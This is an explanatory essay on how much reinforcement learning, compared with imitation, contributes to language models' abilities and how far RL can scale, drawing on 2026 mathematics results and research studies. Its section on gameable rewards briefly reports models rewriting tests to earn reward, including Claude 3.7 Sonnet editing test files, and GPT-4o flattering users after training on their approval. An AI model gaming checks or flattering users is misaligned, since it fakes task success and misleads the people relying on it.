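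By then, models were also solving problems whose answers nobody knew. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra on ten problems, each with no progress on its main question for at least a decade. On September 8, the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The proof shows that they can, because the speed of an initially smooth fluid can grow without limit in a finite time. The system also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

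Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

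### How much of the record belongs to reinforcement learning

The case for crediting RL with the improvement is strongest for o1, because OpenAI left the base model unchanged. Patel and AJ also point out that o1 improved most in subjects with checkable answers. A better base model would probably have led to gains in a wider range of subjects.

Longer thinking also improved results. OpenAI let o1 think for up to 100 times longer than normal on coding problems, and its accuracy kept rising. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* summarises such results in a formula where accuracy depends on a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and of the number of tokens the model writes when answering. A smaller model can therefore match a larger one by thinking for longer. However, extra time only helps a model that can use it. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o could think usefully for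 about a minute, and o1 and R1 for the equivalent of about an hour. Most of that difference came from RL, so part of the improvement from longer thinking is also due to RL.

Dividing the credit for the 2026 results is much harder. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already scored 83.0% on Tier 4, and OpenAI's pretraining loss had begun to fall much faster in the meantime. Some of the last fifteen points probably came from a better base model. RL may also have improved the base models, since developers can train them on solutions that earlier reasoning models found.

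The Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on computation at the time of use. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, copies of an internal model that could run code and message each other. The company launched its first agents on September 1 and had the solution 88 hours later. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price. People also steered the search by moving agents over from other problems after a promising result on a related equation, and by passing the best ideas between groups. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge likewise guided Claude from a simpler setting towards the full Riemann hypothesis, and credited the model with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

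AI systems rarely succeeded without that much computation or guidance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. At Astra's prices, $300 buys at most 6 million output tokens, less than 1/20,000 of what the Navier–Stokes effort used. The problems differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the announced proofs, which took an enormous search and sometimes expert direction, are beyond what a trained model can do routinely. How much RL contributed to the 2026 results is unknown outside the companies, and the experiments that try to separate its effect from that of imitation use much smaller models.

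### Missing, slow and gameable rewards

Every step of the method depends on the reward, and for much work nobody has a reliable one. Mathematics has this difficulty too. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems that asked for complete proofs, and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Lean largely removes this obstacle for any proof that a model can write in it, but business strategy and history have no equivalent.

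Developers can replace the checking program with another model that grades answers against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for answers to medical questions. OpenAI also used a model as judge when it trained its reasoning models to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Model judges let developers use RL in many more subjects, but their grades can be consistently biased. Training on users' approval was part of why GPT-4o began flattering users in 2025.

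Feedback can also come too slowly. RL improves a model over many sequential steps, and Shen and colleagues trained their chess models for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. If each rollout takes ten minutes, 1,000 steps take about a week. If each takes eight hours, the same training takes eleven months, and if each takes a month, it takes 83 years. More computers allow more attempts at once but don't make each attempt finish sooner. Developers can train on shorter tasks and hope the skill extends to longer ones, or start in the middle of a task as *PivotRL* does. Neither helps much when the result depends on the outside world, such as whether customers still use a product after two years.

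The third weakness is that a model can earn the reward without doing the task. Suppose that in one of the two successful attempts in the earlier group of eight, the model wrote a correct function, and in the other it rewrote the tests so that any function would pass. Both attempts receive an advantage of +1.73, and training makes both more likely. If the task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, training reinforces only the attempts that cheat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, edited test files this way. Patel and AJ write that Anthropic greatly reduced the problem in its next generation through better environments, clearer rewards and monitoring, but that engineers tend to find loopholes only after a model has found them.

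### Transfer to work that is hard to check

These limits matter less when training on checkable problems also improves other work, as it sometimes does. o1 became better at legal reasoning, although 80,000 Hours found no sign that OpenAI had trained it explicitly on law. Checking an intermediate result, or dropping an approach that isn't working, is useful in almost any subject.

Controlled evidence is less encouraging. *PivotRL* trained models only on tool use, then tested them on mathematics, science questions and competitive programming. RL raised their scores by an average of 0.2 points, while imitation of the same data lowered them by 9.5. RL therefore preserved the models' other abilities but barely improved them. The experiment used a fairly small model and trained it on one kind of task at a time, so broader training might transfer better.

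The scores that OpenAI published for Astra show a similar unevenness in a leading model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| HealthBench Professional (medical answers) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
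| Internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, but the gains in design, medicine and the life sciences are much smaller than those in mathematics. Professional work is the exception, and OpenAI says it trained the model specifically for professional environments. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the two models both scored 61 on a broad index of ability. Progress can differ even between two subjects where answers can be checked. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra achieved a record score in mathematics but ranked behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

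Models also seem to be improving rapidly on less tidy work. METR found that models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks in its collection as on the others. In a New York Times test in March 2026, most people preferred AI writing to passages by famous novelists, including Ursula K. Le Guin. These results show that models are getting better at hard-to-check work, but they are weak evidence of transfer, because pretraining was improving at the same time and developers can use rubrics and human preferences to train on such work directly.

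In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel accepts that even within mathematics, AI models have improved more at tasks that are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples, than at inventing new theories. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good answer for any job that consists of well-defined problems, and he thinks AI research is largely such a job.

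For other work, developers may have to build training tasks one field at a time. Patel and AJ expected the leading companies to run RL in hundreds of specialised domains. Weak transfer would then matter less in fields where experts can write a good rubric and results come back quickly.

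## How much of the ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement

If developers have to build RL tasks one field at a time, a forecast depends heavily on how much of a model's ability comes from those tasks. If most of the ability comes from imitation, models should be most competent in the subjects people have written about most, and progress should slow near the top of the human range, where there is less left to copy. If most of it comes from RL, models should become competent wherever a program can check the result, even in subjects people have hardly explored, and progress shouldn't slow just because models are approaching the best human performance.

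Performance on software tasks can't show how much of the ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement, because software has both abundant human code to imitate and automatic tests that can supply rewards. AI research has some of each. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss, and thousands of papers describe earlier methods, but neither helps much in choosing a research direction that will produce results in two years.

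### Counting the bits

Toby Ord makes the best-known argument for imitation in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. In pretraining, the model learns the right token after each prediction. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token conveys at most about 16 bits, and Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of training, because the model can already guess much of the text. The scaling law gives almost the same figure, since Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 divided by the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) is 2.8 bits.

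In RL, the model may write many tokens before it learns anything. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for one attempt by an early reasoning model, and guesses a million for long agent tasks. A pass-or-fail reward conveys at most one bit per attempt, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token on the shorter tasks and less than 0.000001 on the longer ones. Pretraining therefore conveys at least 30,000 times as much information per token as RL on the shorter tasks, and at least 3 million times as much as RL on the longer ones.

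Most attempts convey less than one bit. If p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, the average information in the reward is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 50%, successes and failures each contribute 0.5 bits, so the reward conveys 1 bit on average. At 0.1%, successes contribute 0.001 × 9.97 = 0.0100 bits and failures contribute 0.999 × 0.00144 = 0.0014 bits, for a total of about 0.011 bits. The model learns almost nothing from each failure because failure was already almost certain.

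Dwarkesh Patel compares this with showing the model the right answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.1%, seeing it conveys 9.97 bits every time, about 870 times as much as the average reward. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, as Patel assumes, the model gets a decent amount of information from RL only during the last tenfold rise, when it is already fairly good.

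Ord stresses that all these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. A reward for partial success could convey somewhat more than one bit, and some bits are worth more than others. For example, under the scaling law, 2.6 of Chinchilla's 2.8 bits per token belong to E, the part of the loss that no model could remove. Those bits record details such as which of three suitable adjectives a writer happened to choose.

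Ord guesses that RL gives models deep but narrow abilities. DeepMind's early RL agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. If Ord is right, a high score on a subject that developers trained for is weaker evidence of ability in other subjects than it was in the days of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Byrnes and the bits of selection

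The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applied the argument to current models in July 2026. If half of the training computation goes to RL, and each RL token conveys about a ten-thousandth as much information as an imitation token, RL supplies roughly 0.01% of the information the model receives. Byrnes accepts that RL is very useful in practice, but claims that imitation still explains far more of what models can do.

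He illustrates this with "bits of selection", the base-2 logarithm of how much a training stage multiplies the chance of success. Suppose random output would complete a task once in 10^100 attempts, imitation raises the success rate to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%. Imitation has multiplied the chance by 10^97, which is 322 bits, and RL by 900, which is about 10 bits. By this measure, imitation accounts for 97% of the improvement.

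The measure has little to do with usefulness. A model that goes from one success in 10^100 attempts to one in 10^97 also gains 10 bits, but no user would notice. The measure also favours imitation almost automatically, because RL can't start until some attempts succeed, and by then the model has already covered most of the distance from random output. RL scores more bits on longer tasks. In the earlier example of a twenty-step task, raising the success rate at each step from 10% to 95% is worth 3.25 bits per step, or 65 bits in all. But random output would be even less likely to get through twenty steps, so imitation's score would rise too.

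Byrnes's other evidence includes the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the result, so it doesn't keep the reasoning readable, and very heavy RL should push the reasoning away from ordinary language. The reasoning is sometimes odd but mostly readable, which suggests that RL hasn't transformed the models completely. How much RL has changed them is harder to tell. Many developers penalise drift from a reference copy of the model, which also preserves the language, and readable reasoning can still contain new ideas, as a mathematician's notes in plain English can.

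### What base models solve with enough attempts

Several teams have tested whether RL-trained models can solve problems that their base models cannot. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained and base versions of open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, with k as high as 1,024 on some tests. The RL-trained models did much better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

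The pattern became stronger as training went on. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on olympiad-level mathematics problems that the team had kept out of training:

| RL training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single attempt, but the range of problems it could ever solve shrank slightly. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

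Pass@256 can mislead, because RL can make a model much better in ordinary use and still lower this score. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. Raising its success rate to 90% adds only 8 points to that chance, even though the model now usually succeeds on the first attempt. If its success rate on another problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, its chance of solving that problem within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%.

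With so many attempts, some right answers are lucky. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, and found at least one sound solution for five out of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case. But one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct reaches the right answer by accident. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. Code is a better test because programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck, and the pattern there was much the same. In one printed sample of 51 problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

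Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. It outperformed the base model however many attempts each was allowed, so imitation had widened the range of problems it could solve, which RL had not done. This fits Byrnes's view, although R1 had itself developed its reasoning through RL.

### Getting the gains without the training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get RL's results from base models without further training. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of every complete answer to the fourth power and then rescales. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the new probabilities are 61%, 19% and 19%. Nobody can calculate this for all possible texts, so the algorithm repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new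 version based on how probable the two versions are. This took about nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once.

If RL only makes a model favour answers that it already considered likely, power sampling should do about as well. It very nearly did. The first row of this table shows their result for a model specialised in mathematics, and the others come from a newer test by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*:

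| Model and test | Base model | Base model with power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 (Karan and Du) | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 (Zhang and colleagues) | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 (Zhang and colleagues) | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

In the 2025 experiment, power sampling recovered 25 of the 29 points that RL had added. A much simpler method, making the model favour its likeliest next token more strongly, recovered 19, so a good part of RL's effect there was to make the model less random. Power sampling also beat RL on programming problems, though the RL models had been trained only on mathematics, and one of them had become worse at programming than its base model. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as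 well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

The result didn't carry over to a newer model and harder problems. On the AIME problems, power sampling did no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may explain some of the failure, since the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%. But the RL-trained model roughly doubled the base model's score under the same limit. On hard problems, at least, RL does more than increase the probability of answers the base model already favors.

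### Knowing when to use what the model knows

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, suggest what that something is. They sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds of move, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that prompts that move. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer, and wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determined which move to prompt.

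Across four models trained with RL, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model on three mathematics tests, while adjusting only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. For models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, they recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use techniques it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones. Replacing the directions with random ones made the hybrids worse than the base model, so the gains depend on which directions are used. The 11% figure is less certain, because the method may be bad at capturing what the imitating models learned. For the two largest RL-trained models, the hybrids also recovered only 49% to 60% of the improvement on the harder tests.

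Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result more directly. They let the base model, Qwen3-4B, write each answer but substituted the RL-trained version's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did, recovered 35% on its own. The RL-trained model also often paused to check its work, but such pauses help only in the right places. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule to imitate them cut the base model's score from 10.0% to 4.5%.

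In both hybrids, the RL-trained model determines at every step whether to intervene, so the base model isn't working alone. This timing is more than a minor addition. A chess beginner knows how every piece moves and may know what a sacrifice is, but compared with a grandmaster, she mostly lacks the knowledge of when to make one.

### The case that RL adds something new

*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported the opposite result. After unusually long RL training on a wide range of tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved some problems that its base model had failed at every attempt. The paper concluded that RL can find solutions entirely absent from the base model, given enough training and sufficiently unfamiliar tasks.

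Byrnes is not convinced, because the published curves stop at 256 attempts and the problems seem to need long answers with many steps. As in the twenty-step example, RL may only have made each step more reliable, without teaching the model any step it couldn't take before.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) retested a later version, ProRL v2, along with 19 other released models of up to 32 billion parameters. It divided each model's gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished eight times and got wrong every time. The third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four physics and mathematics tests. Even that may be too high, because a model can fail eight times on a problem it can sometimes solve. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained models solved, just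 3.5% still counted after Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions. At the token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics came from finishing in time.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the base model, given 64 attempts at each problem, solved all 29 school mathematics problems that it had seemed able to solve only after RL. In another of the paper's experiments, 2,000 further steps of RL modestly improved reasoning.

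Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that ordinary RL mostly trains on problems the model can already solve. One success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1/8, and a model with that rate is practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Further training can't improve pass@256 on that problem, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model solves fewer other problems. In their run, extending training from 5 to 20 passes over the data raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

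Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training. The average hid this because a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This can work only if training penalizes each failure in its own right, rather than relative to the group's average as in GRPO, so that the model learns to avoid its usual mistakes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that choosing training problems near the limit of the model's ability also let it solve problems the base model had failed 256 times.

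So the usual RL on small models mostly makes them more reliable at problems they could already solve, though RL aimed at problems they fail to solve can extend their range somewhat. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the consensus similarly. The leading companies now spend far more on RL than any of these teams could, and they don't release their base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison where it would matter most.

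### Why a few bits go a long way

Two days after Byrnes, the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an explanation of why RL works so quickly when the bit count suggests it conveys so little information. A few hundred or thousand RL steps can take a model from barely managing a task to completing it almost every time. Clear gains sometimes appear within ten steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing.

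Millidge's explanation is the ratio of signal to noise. Pretraining trains a model to predict every token, but few of those predictions affect whether it can complete a particular task, so most of the bits are noise for that task. RL provides perhaps one bit per attempt, but that bit records whether the model succeeded at the task. Millidge points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts extracts far more bits from the same text, yet usually works less well than RL. The comparison is imperfect because only RL also learns from the failed attempts, but it is still serious evidence against the idea that the number of bits determines how much each method contributes.

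Byrnes saw no contradiction between this and his own view, and the arithmetic supports him. In his example, RL has to supply about 10 bits to raise the success rate on a task from 0.1% to 90%. A single success by a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time conveys 9.97 bits. The little information RL supplies is therefore about enough for a single task, although a skill that works across many different problems would need much more. Millidge accepts that RL could never teach a network language from scratch, and that it only works when pretraining and mid-training have already brought the model close to the required ability.

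Byrnes explains where a model's accumulated abilities came from, while Millidge explains why a little RL improves them so much. A forecaster who confuses these questions will make mistakes, because a stage that supplies 0.01% of the information can still produce most of next year's improvement. Companies that put most of their training computation into RL, as 80,000 Hours reports, evidently expect it to improve their models enough to justify the computation.

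One reward changes the probability of every token in an attempt, so a single bit of information can decide the direction of a large change to a model's parameters. Byrnes suggests that RL's share of the parameter changes should be about as small as its share of the information, but that doesn't follow.

Both accounts lead to similar forecasts for the next few years. Models should improve fastest in fields such as mathematics and software, where people have written a great deal and a program can check the results. Where there is plenty of human writing but no automatic way to check results, better pretraining should still bring progress, but without the sudden jumps that RL produces. Nobody has yet shown what happens to a language model in a field where a program can check the results but there is little or no human writing to learn from.

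### AlphaZero as the comparison

RL can build knowledge that no person has. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess and Go from the rules by playing against itself. It didn't train on human games, so none of its ability came from imitation. Within days it had gone beyond what human players had worked out over centuries.

Several features of board games made this possible. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, whereas a language model chooses among about 100,000 tokens at every step. A program can apply the rules to determine who won with very little computation. Self-play also provides an equally strong opponent, which keeps the chance of winning near 50%, where each result is most informative. Yue and colleagues add that pretraining makes the first rewards possible but also limits what a language model tries. Nearly all its attempts resemble what it has already read, and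 most of those that don't are nonsense and earn no reward.

Solving a famous problem isn't enough to show that a language model can develop new concepts. Byrnes uses the example of a teenager who starts number theory and becomes an expert over many years. Her younger self would not understand her later notes, even where they use ordinary words. By contrast, mathematicians could follow an AI's solution to the unit distance problem, a question in geometry, with concepts they already had or could look up in a human textbook. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are larger achievements and may contain ideas of a new kind, but the fame of the problems and the length of the proofs don't establish that.

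A cleaner test would be to pretrain a model on text with all of a human theory removed, such as group theory, and then run RL on problems that are very hard without it. If the model reinvented the theory, or something equally good, the knowledge would have come from RL. An easier test is to find the decisive step in an RL-trained model's solution, give the base model everything before that step, and see whether the step appears in any of thousands of continuations. In a smaller check of this kind, Yang took a random sample of steps that looked new and that a human reader had confirmed, and found that nine out of ten also appeared in the starting model's own attempts.

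Looking at a single training run may understate what RL contributes, however. Developers already train new base models on solutions that earlier RL-trained models found, and then apply RL again. Each round might go only slightly beyond what its base model could do, but after enough rounds the result could be far from anything people have written, much as mathematics advanced over generations. Imitation would then be passing on knowledge that RL had produced. Byrnes's accounting allows for this, since he counts training on another model's RL-produced reasoning as RL.

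## How far reinforcement learning can be scaled

Each new round of RL needs computation, training tasks and time. Between 2024 and 2026, developers could increase the computation very quickly because they started from almost nothing, so they can't repeat most of that increase.

### A gain that comes once

Suppose a developer's budget for training computation triples every year, and RL begins with 1% of it:

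| Year | Total | RL's share | RL | Pretraining | Growth of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 1 | 99 | |
| 1 | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 | 30× |
| 2 | 900 | 60% | 540 | 360 | 18× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 60% | 1,620 | 1,080 | 3× |

In the first two years, RL grows by a factor of 540 while the budget grows by a factor of 9. The other factor of 60 comes from RL's rising share of the budget, which cannot exceed 100%. From the third year, RL grows only as fast as the budget. Pretraining barely grows in the second year because most of the new computation goes to RL, but its growth then speeds up again.

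The real starting point was similarly low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the RL for DeepSeek-R1 at 147,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), about 5% of the 2.8 million that DeepSeek spent on pretraining. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. Some smaller developers have gone further. *Introducing Composer 1.5*, an announcement from the coding-tool maker Cursor, reports 20 times more RL on the same base model as before, and more computation after pretraining than during it.

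### RL's share in 2026

Published estimates of RL's current share of training computation conflict. 80,000 Hours calls it a majority, but doesn't specify the unit. Genewein and colleagues write that the stages after pretraining have begun to match and overtake pretraining, but they include mid-training, which is imitation, in those stages. A commenter on Byrnes's *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, from July 2026, guesses 20% for RL and 80% for imitation, counting mid-training as imitation.

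The unit matters because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. A model in RL spends much of its time writing text one token at a time, which leaves part of each chip idle. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, and RL 5% to 20%. At the midpoints, a developer who divides chip time equally between the two does only a third of the total arithmetic in RL. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, estimates a similar ratio, with utilisation at 85% for continued pretraining and 35% for the first RL stage. The developers also reserved 32 chips during each RL stage for models that graded the answers, and another company might not count such chips.

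All these shares are of the computation used to train a finished model. According to the title of Epoch AI's article, companies spend most of their research computation on other work, so RL could take up most of a final training run and still be a modest part of the total.

Chip time is the better unit for judging how much room is left, because developers have a limited number of chips. The disagreement also matters less than it seems, because RL's share could rise at most fivefold from 20% and less than twofold from 60%, whereas it could have risen a hundredfold from 1%.

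Developers also have good reason to keep RL's share well below 100%. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering a coding model's pretraining loss improved its performance after RL, much as Shen and colleagues found in chess. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) optimises how a fixed budget is divided among the stages, and finds that better pretraining also reduces the damage that wrong labels do in fine-tuning.

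### Ord's estimate of the returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates how much additional RL improves a model, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows the model's score on AIME problems as the computation used for RL training rises about a hundredfold, and the other shows the same for computation used for thinking. He reads the charts as showing that a hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added 30 points for thinking but only about 16 for RL. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL computation.

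Later models fit this estimate. Increasing RL training 10,000-fold across o1 and o3 raised the score from 26% to 88%. o3 had ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its results with about a third of the tokens, as the estimate would predict. GPT-5 made a similar gain over o3, although Ord only infers that it had ten times as much RL.

Much of the benefit of RL comes from longer thinking. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the model it was probably built from. With equally long answers, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and this produced most of the improvement. The RL in such early models added perhaps 1% to the one-time cost of training, while the longer thinking multiplied the cost of every answer by about 30.

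Ord's comparison with pretraining is even less favourable to RL. Earlier studies had estimated that 100 times more pretraining, roughly one GPT generation, improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more thinking. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking, matching that improvement would take about a million times more RL.

This didn't matter much while RL was a small part of the cost of training. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that companies might get "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 by increasing RL 10 or 100 times, and that cheap scaling would then be over. A month earlier, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he had allowed for only one more jump.

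### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training open models, mostly on mathematics, and fitted this curve to the success rate on problems kept out of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL computation, R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the upper limit the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

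Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, and B is 2, about the value for the team's best method. At C_mid, the model reaches 40%. It reaches 56% with three times as much computation and 59.6% with ten times as much. Another tenfold increase would add less than half a percentage point.

In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely. A developer can therefore tell from a partial run whether it is worth continuing. But the curve's ceiling applies only to a particular model, training method and set of problems. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, although both slowed progress at first. A much larger model surpassed the smaller one using a sixth as much RL computation.

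Studies from 2026 agree that performance during RL often follows a predictable curve, but the curve's shape varies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success rates rising steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, including on tasks outside the training set. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain theoretically why both S-shaped and logarithmic curves can fit. In their experiments, how well an early curve predicted later results depended on the training problems and the subject of the test.

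In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that learned two video games from scratch. The average game score was hard to extrapolate, so they rated the agents against each other with Elo scores, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in computation added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, this means the agent with more computation does better than the previous one about four times out of five. The trend held for up to 100 times more computation, but Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment has such a law.

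A straight line on a logarithmic chart may be the middle of an S-curve, as Ord says of the line on OpenAI's chart. If so, his slope is too optimistic for a developer who keeps adding computation to the same model and tasks, though it may be too pessimistic for one who keeps improving both.

### What models have done since

Models have improved faster than Ord's conclusion suggested. In August 2025, the 80,000 Hours article's author predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they had saturated the test by September 2026.

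Ord's slope could still be right despite this, because he had left room for up to a hundredfold increase in RL, and developers also had better base models by then. He wrongly assumed that pretraining had stalled for good, but he was right that the best results would need far more thinking. 80,000 Hours estimates that the Navier–Stokes solution took the equivalent of about a thousand years of human thought.

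OpenAI's models up to GPT-5 are cleaner evidence about the later stages. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining. The gains were large, but RL used little compute for most of that time, so the gains are compatible with Ord's view that later ones would require much more compute.

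Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the 10,000-fold figure rests on a few points read from charts without absolute numbers. The figure also depends on OpenAI's early methods, which the company had little reason to make efficient while RL was a small expense. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method's results improved more than twice as fast with computation as those of DeepSeek's GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Better methods could therefore make up for a good part of the slower growth in computation.

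Epoch AI's other reply is that developers can train models on the results of long thinking. Suppose a model needs $1 worth of thinking to answer a certain kind of question well. Answering 100 million such questions would cost $100 million. The developer could instead spend $500,000 generating 500,000 long solutions, keep the correct ones, and train the next model to reach the same answers with one cent's worth of thinking. Answering all 100 million questions would then cost $1 million.

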